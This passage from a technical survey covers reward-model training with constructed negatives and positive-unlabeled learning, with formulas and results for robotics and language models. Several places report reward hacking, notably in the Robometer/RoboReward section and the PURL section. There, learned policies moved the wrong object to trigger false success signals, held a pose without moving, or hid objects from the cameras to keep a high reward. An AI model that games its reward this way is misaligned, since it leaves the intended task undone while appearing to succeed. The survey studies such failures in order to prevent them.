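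Liu and colleagues then used the reward models to improve a 9-billion-parameter language model, either by best-of-N sampling or by direct preference optimization (DPO) on the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses. A language model judged the results against GPT-4's answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Method | Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
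|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

ODIN, an earlier method, corrects a reward model only for length. It achieved almost four fifths of RRM's gain in the length-controlled win rate, which suggests that most of that gain came from removing the bias toward long answers. But ODIN lowered the ordinary win rate while RRM raised it, so RRM's random responses probably corrected something besides length.

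Removing the ties lowered the length-controlled win rate only from 52.5% to 51.7%, and it slightly raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

### Damaging a good answer

A mismatched or random response is usually wrong in an obvious way. CROME, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, produces less obvious negatives by asking a language model to make an answer worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, while changing as little else as possible. It then labels the original answer as the better of the two. CROME also has the model improve weak answers in one respect at a time, and it keeps RRM's practice of labeling pairs of irrelevant responses as ties.

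Across the six cases, CROME beat RRM by 6 to 12 points on safety and by 1 to 10 points on reasoning. On Chat Hard, it ranged from 3 points worse to 6 points better. This makes sense because unsafe answers and faulty calculations are normally on topic, so a reward model can't detect them by checking relevance.

For software agents, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes corruptions such as dropping one of the user's constraints, getting a budget wrong or blindly retrying a tool after an error. *OS-Oracle* (2025) trained a critic for computer-use agents on 50,000 good and 50,000 bad actions, and the critic did better with constructed bad actions than with ones a GPT model had labeled as bad.

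In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train PRISM, a reward model that scores each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. They consider steps from other problems too easy to reject, so they create harder negatives by taking a later step from the same solution, unchanged, and labeling it as a bad continuation at an earlier point. This increased their training set from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000. On one benchmark, the share of wrong steps that the model accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, although they also changed the loss function and the order of training examples.

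A step that comes too early in a solution may still be true. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of stating the root of a quadratic equation before the simplifications that lead to it. A capable solver might reasonably skip those simplifications, but PRISM's labels train the reward model to give that solution a lower score.

### Wrong instructions and rewound videos

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates failure examples from such demonstrations. Its reward model takes a video and an instruction and predicts progress from 0 to 1. The target at frame $t$ of a $T$-frame video is $t/T$ if the video matches the instruction and 0 if it shows some other task.

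Rewinding imitates an attempt that goes wrong partway. The program plays a video up to frame $i$ and then adds the preceding frames in reverse order. The $t$-th rewound frame gets a target of $(i-t)/T$, where $T$ is the number of frames in the original video. If a ten-frame video shows a robot picking up a cup, rewinding three frames from frame 6 makes the robot appear to drop the cup, and the targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

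Removing rewinding lowered the correlation between ReWiND's ranking of attempts and their true ranking from 0.82 to 0.56. With the full method, an hour of reinforcement learning on a real two-armed robot raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) applied these ideas to more than a million videos and a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. The model also learns from comparisons, by predicting which of two videos carries out the instruction better. The worse video shows a different task, a rewound demonstration or a poorer attempt at the same task. In half of the different-task pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, so that the model can't rely on differences between datasets, such as the background.

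Liang and colleagues removed each kind of pair in turn and tested the model on robots and scenes it hadn't seen. A ranking score of 1 means the model put failed, mediocre and successful attempts in the right order every time.

| Training pairs | Ranking score | Average reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.643 | 0.320 |
| No different-task pairs | 0.560 | 0.260 |
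| No poorer attempts | 0.585 | 0.235 |
| No rewound videos | 0.480 | 0.150 |

Rewound videos mattered most, even though the training data included many recorded failures.

Robometer also improved policies. A robot arm's original policy succeeded in taking a bowl out of a dish rack and putting it on the table in 20% of trials. After about 40 minutes of reinforcement learning with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded in 85%. With rewards from an earlier model, RoboReward, it reached 55%.

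During training, RoboReward produced 45 false success detections, often when the robot moved the wrong object, and 6 correct ones. Robometer produced 18 correct detections and no false ones. False successes were especially harmful here because each one ended the episode. The robot received −1 plus the predicted progress at every step before success, so it could stop the penalties by moving the wrong object.

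In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had also trained on constructed negatives. They kept each successful video and had language models write new instructions that it would satisfy only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and none for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short, and used a vision-language model to reject examples with doubtful labels. The next table gives their smaller model's average error on a scale from 1 to 5.

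| Training data | Whole benchmark | Recordings of real policies |
|---|---|---|
| No constructed negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| New instructions only | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| New instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

The constructed negatives greatly reduced the error on the whole benchmark but made no meaningful difference on recordings of real policies. Lee and colleagues built much of the benchmark with the same procedure as the training data, although people checked its labels. Part of the overall improvement therefore comes from training on the same type of example. All three models had also trained on real failures, so the experiment doesn't show how well constructed negatives would work without them.

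### What easy negatives leave untaught

A reward model learns very little from random responses once it can recognize relevance. If the correct response scores 5 points higher than the random one, the pair adds 0.007 to the Bradley-Terry loss. A nearly correct response that scores half a point lower than the correct one adds 0.47, about 70 times as much.

Robometer picked the right video 97.6% of the time when two videos showed different tasks, but 82.5% of the time when they showed better and worse attempts at the same task. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) had already suggested adding failures from similar scenes to the training data, so that a reward model learns to judge whether the robot completed the task and not just whether the right objects are present.

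Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, found this problem in Robometer on a cup-stacking task. Some cups were already stacked, and Robometer predicted about 50% progress before the robot had moved anything. Reinforcement learning with these rewards lowered the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%.

Shortened videos cause similar errors. *ProgressCompass* (2026) stopped videos early while keeping the full instruction, and Robometer's progress estimates were off by an average of 32.7 points out of 100, compared with 7.3 for the paper's own model. The test used only 15 constructed negatives of three kinds.

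### How many random pairings are wrong

Suppose a program pairs 64 instructions with random responses from a large dataset, and each response has a 5% chance of being valid for its new instruction. The expected number of wrong labels is

$$64\times 0.05=3.2,$$

and the chance that all 64 labels are right is $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%.

The answer is different if the only overlap is within one group of instructions that share a valid response and make up 5% of the dataset. A label is then wrong only if the instruction and the response both come from that group, which happens in $0.05\times0.05=0.25\%$ of pairings, or an average of 0.16 out of 64. A designer therefore needs to know how often a response fits another instruction, not just how many instructions have a near-duplicate.

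Overlapping tasks are easy to find in robot data. One of Robometer's sources includes "put all the oranges in the basket" as well as the shorter tasks "pick orange" and "place orange". Robometer's rule for different-task pairs requires only that the two instructions differ, so a video of a robot filling the basket could get zero progress for picking up an orange. Rewinding also produces false negatives, since a reversed video of stirring a pot still shows stirring.

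Filtering out easy negatives can increase the share of wrong labels. If an outside response is as good as the prompt's own, an ordinary reward model should give each about a 50% chance of winning. The label assigns 100% to the prompt's own response, so RRM's filter would keep the pair. Suppose the filter keeps a third of the 64 pairings, including all the wrong ones. The 3.2 wrong labels would then make up 15% of the roughly 21 remaining pairings, up from 5%. This lowers the score for valid behavior from 0.95 to 0.87, by the earlier calculation for an ideal classifier with balanced classes.

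Careful construction can keep the rate of false negatives low. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) measures how similar passages are to a search query. Random passages averaged 0.20, negatives written by GPT-5 averaged 0.56 and correct passages averaged 0.73. Two other language models checked a sample of the GPT-5 negatives and confirmed 95–96% as related to the query but not correct answers. If those models were right, at most about 5% were false negatives. But search queries often have a definite answer, and it is harder to check whether an open-ended response is wrong.

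### Whether some false negatives are worth accepting

Agrawal and colleagues argue that a reward model does more harm by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. Suppose a share $p$ of a language model's responses are correct, and the reward model accepts all of these and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of best-of-N selection approaches

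$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

If 40% of responses are correct and the reward model accepts half of the wrong ones, accuracy can't rise above 57%. If it instead rejects half of the correct responses and every wrong one, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, because the samples will almost certainly include a correct response that it accepts.

This is a good reason to use difficult negatives, but wrong labels can still do harm. The formula describes the errors of a finished reward model, and a false negative in the training data can cause either kind of error. In AGILE, for example, too many false negatives mainly led the reward model to accept states that didn't satisfy the instruction. The argument is also only about whether the selected answer is correct, not about which correct answers the reward model rejects. If the reward model has learned to reject every solution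 that skips a step, drawing more samples won't get such a solution selected.

### Varying the difficulty and number of negatives

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained a code-completion model to avoid invented code, using easy, medium or hard negatives. Each training set had 5,000 examples and the same mix of programming languages and error types. The share of completions that exactly matched the correct code rose from 32.7% with easy negatives to 37.4% with medium ones, but only to 37.7% with hard ones. For three of the four error types, a looser measure of similarity to the correct code was highest with medium negatives.

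Matching good and bad examples more closely also helped robots. *WorldGuide* (2026) compares successful and failed attempts, and reports that its model mostly learned incidental differences, such as scene layout, from random pairs. Choosing pairs from the same stage of the task recovered most of the lost performance. Choosing the most similar-looking pair within that stage added about one more percentage point.

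More negatives can help if they add something new. In a text-search experiment, *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) kept 15 existing negatives per query and added up to ten generated ones. The ranking quality score rose from 56.75 with no generated negatives to 59.02 with three and 60.65 with ten.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on a few successful demonstrations and failures from one of four sources: a person guiding the robot's arm, the robot's own policy, videos of human hands, or a simulator. For the last three, they collected 20 to 30 recordings per task, but the best reward models used only ten.

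They then used the fine-tuned models to train a real robot on three tasks. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the fine-tuned versions. Guiding the arm by hand gave the best result, but with 60 trials per version, the differences between sources could easily be due to chance. The robot experiment also didn't test a version fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, so some of the improvement may have come from those demonstrations.

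Accuracy on recorded attempts only roughly predicted these results. In the pouring task, the model fine-tuned on simulated failures and the original Robometer scored a failed attempt similarly, but training with the fine-tuned model gave a success rate of 60%, compared with 35% for the original.

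## Correcting for good behavior among the unlabeled examples

A filter like AGILE's removes only the wrong labels it can find in a set of negatives. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning corrects for wrong labels without identifying them individually. It trains a classifier on known good examples, called positives, and on unlabeled examples, some good and some bad. The designer supplies an estimate of the share of unlabeled examples that are good, and the training loss corrects for that share as a whole.

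### Deriving the loss

Suppose a share $\eta$ of the unlabeled examples is good. This share is the class prior. Let $D$ be the classifier's score, and write $L^+$ for the average loss from labeling a set of examples good, $-\log D$, and $L^-$ for the average loss from labeling them bad, $-\log(1-D)$. The subscripts $P$, $N$ and $U$ stand for the known positives, the true negatives and the unlabeled mixture. With complete labels, training would minimize

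$$\eta L_P^+ + (1-\eta)L_N^-.$$

Nobody has a set of true negatives, so a program can't compute $L_N^-$ directly. But the unlabeled data contain positives and negatives in known proportions, which means that

$$L_U^- = \eta L_P^- + (1-\eta)L_N^-, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (1-\eta)L_N^- = L_U^- - \eta L_P^-.$$

Substituting this into the loss leaves only terms that a program can compute:

$$\eta L_P^+ + L_U^- - \eta L_P^-.$$

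For example, suppose 40% of a robot's unlabeled attempts are good, and the classifier scores good attempts 0.9 and bad ones 0.2. The loss for labeling an attempt bad is 2.303 if it is good and 0.223 if it is bad, so the average loss over the unlabeled attempts is $0.4\times2.303+0.6\times0.223=1.055$. The program subtracts the good attempts' share, $0.4\times2.303=0.921$, which it estimates from the known good attempts. This leaves 0.134, the bad attempts' share.

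The correction also changes the score that an ideal classifier gives. If behavior $x$ has frequency $p_P(x)$ among the known positives and $p_U(x)$ among the unlabeled examples, its ideal score is

$$D(x)=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta\,p_P(x)}{p_U(x)}\Big\}.$$

Behavior that is always good makes up $\eta p_P(x)$ of the unlabeled data, so it scores 1 however common it becomes. In GAIL, its score would fall toward 0.5 as it became more common.

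### Estimates below zero

The derivation is exact for averages over unlimited data. With a small set of positives, a large neural network can memorize them, and the estimate breaks down. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.4 and the network gives 0.999 to each demonstration it has memorized and 0.01 to everything else. The estimated loss is then

$$0.4\times0.001+0.010-0.4\times6.908=-2.75.$$

A real average loss can't be negative. Raising the score of the memorized demonstrations to 0.9999 lowers the estimate further, to −3.67, so training keeps favoring more memorization.

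Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) observed this in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. They trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 digits labeled as even and 59,900 unlabeled ones. The estimated loss on the training data fell below zero, and the network ended with a higher loss on new digits than an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits.

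Their remedy uses the fact that $L_U^- - \eta L_P^-$ stands for a loss on true negatives, which is never below zero. They therefore don't let the estimate go below zero either:

$$\eta L_P^+ + \max\{0,\ L_U^- - \eta L_P^-\}.$$

In the example, the second term becomes 0 and the total is 0.0004, which leaves almost nothing to gain from memorizing. When the term is negative for a batch of data, the training program also adjusts the network to raise the term, which undoes some of the memorization. The limit makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

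They tested the method on four datasets of images, text and numerical features, with 1,000 known positives each. The version without the limit overfitted on all four, but the non-negative version didn't. It also beat an ordinary classifier on three of the datasets and matched it on the fourth, even though the ordinary classifier had roughly 250 to 560 known negatives.

This comparison bears directly on feedback efficiency, because it gives a rough idea of how many labeled failures an unlabeled dataset can replace. Kiryo and colleagues cite a theoretical result that favors PU learning when

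$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{n_P}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_U}}<\frac{1-\eta}{\sqrt{n_N}},$$

where $n_P$, $n_U$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of positives, unlabeled examples and true negatives. With $\eta=0.5$, 1,000 positives and 50,000 unlabeled examples, the condition holds up to about 600 true negatives. More unlabeled data can't raise this number above 1,000, because the number of positives also limits accuracy. The result doesn't cover networks flexible enough to memorize their training data, so it is only a guide.

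All these experiments used the correct $\eta$. When Kiryo and colleagues supplied values up to 20% too low or too high, underestimates did more harm. On one image dataset, a value 20% too high gave the best result, probably because it moved the method further from the version that overfits. New work still builds on the non-negative loss. For instance, *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts it to data in which one class is rare, just as successes are rare early in robot training.

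### Positives have to be representative

The derivation uses the known positives to stand in for the positives hidden in the mixture. This works only if the two groups are alike. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, state the condition as an assumption that labeled positives are "selected completely at random" from all positives. If every good example has the same chance $c$ of getting a label, then

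$$P(\text{labeled}\mid x)=c\,P(\text{good}\mid x).$$

An ordinary classifier that treats unlabeled examples as negatives estimates the left side. Its scores are too low by a constant factor, but they rank examples correctly. A designer who only needs a ranking, as in best-of-N sampling, therefore loses nothing in principle by treating unlabeled examples as bad. The size of the scores matters if the program compares them with a fixed threshold or adds them to other rewards.

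Elkan and Noto correct the size by dividing by an estimate of $c$. They estimate $c$ by averaging the classifier's scores on held-out labeled examples. In a test with artificial data, 20 such examples gave an estimate of 0.193 when the true value was 0.2. They also expected about 10% of 4,906 unlabeled protein records to be positive. A manual check had found 348 positives, or 7%.

Their estimate of $c$ requires labeled examples to be unmistakably good, a requirement Kiryo and colleagues call unrealistic. Suppose some successes look exactly like failures, so that only half the examples that look that way are good. The classifier outputs half of $c$ for them, which lowers the average, so the estimate of $c$ is too low and the resulting estimate of $\eta$ is too high.

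Data alone can't determine $c$, the share of good examples that get a label. Bekker and Davis (2018) explain in their survey, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, that missing labels can mean either that good examples are rare or that they seldom get labeled. If 10% of recorded attempts have a positive label, perhaps 10% were good and all of them were labeled, or perhaps half were good and one in five of those was labeled. An extra assumption can decide between these, such as that some recognizable kind of example is always good. If a cup standing on the shelf always means success, $c$ can be estimated as the share of attempts ending that way that have a positive label.

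Robot demonstrations usually come from a separate session, and their number depends only on how many the engineers chose to record. Elkan and Noto point out that $\eta$ can't be identified from this kind of data, so here too we need an extra assumption to set its value.

Labeled positives are often not a random sample of all positives. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that they may be easier to obtain or more obviously positive than the others. Bekker and Davis give the example of diseases with few symptoms, which doctors diagnose less often.

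Suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf by its handle in 30% of attempts and by its rim in 20%, and fails in the other 50%. The designer correctly sets $\eta$ to 0.5. In a representative set of demonstrations, 40% would use the rim, and rim grips would score $0.5\times0.4/0.2=1$. If only 10% of demonstrations use the rim, the score drops to 0.25. If none do, the score is 0, the same as for a failed attempt.

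PU learning can therefore correct for good behavior that resembles the demonstrations, but it still treats new kinds of good behavior as bad, even when $\eta$ is exactly right. This is a serious limitation for a learner that might find a better method than its teacher's.

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) proposes a quick statistical test of that assumption, which compares the real labels with artificial ones that satisfy it. If the labels fail the test, a program can give more weight to positives that had a low chance of being labeled, if it can estimate that chance. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* tries to avoid estimating it by making a different assumption about how labels arise. But no weighting can help with a kind of success that is never labeled.

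### A success classifier in place of GAIL's

Xu and Denil applied the non-negative loss to reward models and called the method Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning (PURL). In its imitation version, the demonstrations are the positives and the learner's replay buffer is the unlabeled mixture. GAIL's classifier learns to tell the expert from the learner, while PURL's is meant to tell success from failure, whoever produced it. (The loss that Xu and Denil write out for imitation has the two datasets exchanged inside the maximum, but their general formula is correct.)

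Xu and Denil tested it on a simulated two-legged walker and a simulated robot arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack one block on another. They used 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking. The classifiers saw only camera images, while the policies received exact measurements of positions and joints, so that differences in results would come mainly from the reward. They ran each method five times.

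On the walker, every method came close to expert performance. On lifting, the original GAIL learned nothing. A stronger version, which randomly altered the images to make memorization harder, did learn, but PURL learned faster and nearly matched the expert. On stacking, GAIL's classifier began to overfit after about 10 million steps. PURL did much better, though it stayed below the expert.

On the lifting task, PURL's classifier didn't overfit as GAIL's did. It kept classifying all the held-out demonstrations as successes and still rejected recorded failures. This is good evidence that the correction fixed the problem it targeted.

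As the policy improved, PURL's classifier also counted more of the learner's rollouts as successes, ending with a share close to the assumed $\eta$ of 0.5. Xu and Denil treat this as a sign of accuracy, but it is weak evidence. If the true share of successes is at least $\eta$, the ideal scores over the unlabeled data average exactly $\eta$, so the loss itself pushes the classifier toward that result.

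PURL treats every demonstration as good. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) reverses PURL's roles to handle demonstrations of mixed quality, treating the learner's behavior as the known class and the demonstrations as the unlabeled mixture. It reports better performance when some demonstrations are poor.

### Setting unreliable rewards to zero

PURL can also protect an ordinary reward model from exploitation. Here the classifier judges whether the reward model is reliable in a given state. Its positives are the states on which the reward model was trained, where engineers can check the model's error, and its unlabeled examples are again the learner's experience. The policy receives

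$$\tilde r(s)=\begin{cases}\hat r(s) & \text{if } D(s)>0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This requires rewards that are never negative, so that 0 is the lowest possible value.

Xu and Denil trained the reward models on true rewards for trajectories from policies at every stage of learning, from random to expert. They compared PURL with three alternatives: the reward model alone, the lowest prediction from several reward models, and a reliability classifier that treated all of the learner's experience as negative.

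On the walker, training with the single reward model soon stalled. Taking the lowest of several models' predictions worked better at first, but performance then fell because none of the models was reliable in the new states. Both kinds of reliability classifier avoided this. On lifting, only non-negative PURL matched a policy trained on the true reward. On stacking, non-negative PURL again performed best, while the classifier that treated all the learner's experience as negative did equally well at first and then got worse. Treating the learner's experience as bad was therefore adequate early in training but harmful later, as the derivation predicts.

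The failures of the unprotected reward model show how a learner can exploit unrated states:

- The walker held a walking pose without moving and still received a high reward.
- In the lifting task, the gripper moved out of the camera's view. The reward stayed high even after the arm had dropped the banana.
- In the stacking task, the arm hid all the objects from the cameras.

PURL gave these states a reward of zero. In the lifting case, it did so as soon as the gripper left the camera's view, before the arm dropped anything. The classifier had detected an unfamiliar image, not a failure, so it would presumably also have given zero to a successful lift outside the camera's view.

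In the lifting task, Xu and Denil also changed the shape of the irrelevant objects on the table between collecting the data and training the policy. An overfitted classifier can use such a difference to recognize the learner. In both uses, PURL beat the corresponding method that treated all experience as negative. With a supervised reward model, it stayed close to the best possible performance.

### Too low and too high a class prior

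Xu and Denil chose $\eta$ by trying several values. They settled on 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking in the imitation version, and on 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 in the version with a reward model. A designer without access to the true reward would need another way to find the best value, such as watching the resulting policies.

On the lifting task, the imitation classifier labeled almost everything a failure when $\eta$ was low and everything a success when it was high. The best policy came from $\eta = 0.5$, the value at which the classifier correctly classified both held-out demonstrations and recorded failures.

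If the designer assumes a share $\eta'$ smaller than the true share $\eta$, the formula for the ideal score gives good behavior a score of $\eta'/\eta$. With $\eta'=0.2$ and $\eta=0.5$, that score is 0.4, which counts as failure.

A high $\eta'$ weakens the loss on bad behavior. Suppose the demonstrations score 0.9 and $\eta'$ is 0.5. The program subtracts $0.5\times2.303=1.15$ from the loss on unlabeled data. If every rollout in the buffer is a failure with a score of 0.68, the loss on unlabeled data is also about 1.15, so the difference is zero and, because of the limit, lowering the failures' scores further wouldn't reduce the loss. The scores can stay that high, but they don't have to. In Xu and Denil's lifting experiment with $\eta'=0.5$, the classifier still rejected held-out failures throughout training.

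The tuned values aren't necessarily estimates of how often the robot succeeded. Stacking had the highest value even though it was the hardest task. PURL's classifiers also score single states, and the start of a failed attempt can look like the start of a successful one. It isn't obvious how to count such a state, so even a designer who knew the robot's exact success rate would have to tune $\eta$.

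### Mixed data that don't change

PU learning is better suited to a fixed dataset, because the share of good behavior in it doesn't change. Żołna and colleagues used PU learning in an offline learning method called ORIL. ORIL trains a reward model to distinguish demonstrations from unlabeled episodes, uses it to give every recorded step a reward, and then trains a policy by offline reinforcement learning. The policy imitates a recorded action only when that action has a higher estimated long-run value than the policy's own choice.

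Each of their four simulated manipulation tasks had 8,000 episodes, about 25% of them successful. They used roughly one in sixteen of the successful episodes as demonstrations and removed the rewards from the rest. The table gives the average return over three runs for two of the tasks, out of a maximum of 400.

| Training | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning, demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
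| Behavioral cloning, all data | 103 | 210 |
| Reward of 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| Ordinary classifier | 173 | 232 |
| PU classifier (ORIL) | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

Giving every unlabeled step a reward of zero did worse on Slide than ignoring the unlabeled data. On that task, most of ORIL's improvement over these fixed rewards came from training a classifier. On Stack banana, the classifier and the PU loss contributed about equally. An ordinary classifier did worse than ORIL on three of the four tasks.

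Żołna and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.5 throughout, about twice the share of successful episodes. They left out the limit at zero. To prevent memorization, they relied on altered images and trained the reward model with only half of the unlabeled data. Without the limit, overestimating $\eta$ is less dangerous than in PURL. An overestimate raises the score of good behavior, but the loss still favors low scores for behavior that never appears in the demonstrations.

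One of their experiments also tests how much the true share of good episodes matters. They doubled the size of four datasets by adding only poor episodes, which roughly halved that share, and kept $\eta$ at 0.5. Performance was about the same on one walking task and 10% higher on a task of turning an object with a finger, but it fell by 13% on a swimming task and by 27% on a running humanoid. The performance of a policy that cloned all the data fell by 37% on the walking task and 23% on the swimming task. A fixed $\eta$ can therefore work on some tasks even when it is far from the true share, although the extra data could also have affected the offline algorithm in other ways.

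Later offline methods use the same correction differently. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) first trains a PU classifier to pick out "safe" negatives, then trains the final classifier on these and the demonstrations. It reports that its results weren't sensitive to $\eta$.

Bekker and Davis describe an older way to select safe negatives. This method hides some known positives among the unlabeled examples as "spies", trains an ordinary classifier, and keeps as negatives only the unlabeled examples that score below every spy. The cutoff is unreliable when there are few known positives, because there are then few spies.

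*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) applies the non-negative loss to offline learning with many possible goals, where behavior that is useless for one goal may be right for another. *Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (2022) runs its policy in a learned simulation of the environment and adds the results to the unlabeled data. The share of good behavior in that data therefore changes as the policy trains, even though the recorded data stay the same.

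### Language models

Logs of users' reactions to a chatbot are a natural example of positive and unlabeled data. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't copy it may have liked it too. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated such logs by taking three datasets with explicit ratings and hiding all the negative labels and some of the positive ones. They then trained reward models on the resulting data and measured how much of the variation in the true labels the models' scores explained, where 1 is perfect.

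| Dataset | Unlabeled treated as negative | PU loss | Non-negative PU loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The correction more than doubled the figure on two datasets and helped less on the third. The limit at zero made only a small difference, perhaps because Wang and colleagues trained a small network on top of a frozen language model and stopped early, which leaves less room for memorization. A method that also accounted for unequal rates of feedback did better than both on all three datasets.

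Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, borrow the idea without the loss. A large model, the teacher, writes one answer to each prompt, which serves as the known positive. A small model, the student, writes several answers of its own, and these are the unlabeled examples. SPIN would label them all as worse than the teacher's answer. Kou and colleagues instead have the student score its own answers with the teacher's answer in view. If $r_k$ is the score of answer $k$ minus the score of the teacher's answer, its weight in training is proportional to

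$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma r_k}}\,e^{r_k/\tau},$$

where $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are settings. The student then shifts probability toward the answers with the largest weights. This takes one call to the teacher per prompt instead of one for every answer. Kou and colleagues report better results than fine-tuning on the teacher's answers or using the teacher as a judge, in writing, mathematics and image captioning.

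The proof that the weights preserve the order of the student's scores doesn't show that the scores are right. The method also has no class prior, so it never estimates how many of the answers are good. With both settings at 1, three answers with $r$ of 0, −1 and −3 get weights of 83%, 16% and under 1%. If $r$ is 3 points lower for all three, the weights are 88%, 12% and under 1%. A poor group therefore trains the student almost as strongly as a good one, and the least bad answer in it gets most of the weight.

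### A share that changes during training

PURL keeps $\eta$ fixed while the policy improves, although Xu and Denil acknowledge that it should rise. The ideal scores show how a fixed $\eta$ affects good behavior. The columns use Xu and Denil's three settings for imitation.

| True share of good behavior | Assumed 0.25 | Assumed 0.5 | Assumed 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
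| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A fixed class prior delays the decline in the score for good behavior but doesn't prevent it. If the assumed share of good behavior is 0.5, the score stays at 1 until half of the unlabeled data are good, then eventually falls to 0.5, as it does with GAIL's classifier. If the assumed share is 0.25, the score falls below 0.5. The policy can still learn as long as failures score lower than successes, which may be why 0.25 was good enough for the walker. The decline matters more for PURL's reliability classifier, because any state that scores below 0.5 loses all its reward.

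The replay buffer reduces the problem by keeping old attempts. If the success rate rises steadily from 0 to 100% over the period that the buffer covers, half of the stored attempts are successes. This may partly explain why 0.5 worked so well in Xu and Denil's experiments. But if training continues at a high success rate, the old failures eventually drop out of the buffer.

Xu and Denil suggest raising $\eta$ on a schedule or keeping a running estimate of it. A schedule requires the designer to predict how fast the policy will improve. For a running estimate, *Alternate Estimation of a Classifier and the Class-Prior* (2018) offers a possible method. The method trains a classifier with the current estimate of $\eta$, uses the classifier to make a new estimate, and repeats. With unlimited data, the estimate converges to the true share of positives if it starts above that share and if the true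 share is the largest one consistent with the data.

In reinforcement learning, the data change between estimates of $\eta$, and the policy is trained to score highly on the classifier that produces those estimates. If the policy finds failures that the classifier mistakes for successes, the estimate rises. A higher estimate makes the classifier more lenient, which can lead it to accept more failures. Nobody seems to have shown that a running estimate stays accurate under these conditions.

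People could instead judge a random sample of recent attempts. If 40 of 100 are good, the true share of good attempts is probably between 30% and 50%. Ten such checks would take 1,000 judgments, more than the roughly 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for each robot task. Frequent checks would therefore cancel much of the reduction in human feedback. Samples of 25 would require fewer judgments, but the margin of error would grow to about 20 percentage points.

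The judgments would also identify some definite failures, which could serve as known negatives. Xu and Denil derive a loss that combines known positives, known negatives and unlabeled data, but they didn't test it. The attempts that people judged good would help too, because they come from the learner's own behavior and can include good methods that the expert never demonstrated.

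## Treating missing user feedback as disapproval

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning usually assumes that every good example has the same chance of getting a positive label. That assumption is hard to defend when people respond only when they feel like it. Someone may thank a chatbot for its sympathy, copy its code without comment and do nothing after a good answer about history. Treating every missing response as disapproval therefore confuses what people like with what they tend to react to.

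### What a trainer's silence means

The problem is easiest to see when one person trains one simple agent. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues had volunteers teach a virtual dog to run toward a rat, which could appear at 12 points around the screen. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The table shows how trainers used silence in two studies.

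| Strategy | After a right move | After a wrong move | Training sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually reward | Usually punishment | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Usually reward | Usually silence | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 |

Loftin and colleagues turn this into a probability model. A trainer misjudges a move with probability $\epsilon$. She stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ if she thinks the move was right, and with probability $\mu^-$ if she thinks it was wrong. The chance of silence is then

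$$(1-\epsilon)\mu^+ + \epsilon\mu^- \ \text{ after a right move},\qquad \epsilon\mu^+ + (1-\epsilon)\mu^- \ \text{ after a wrong one}.$$

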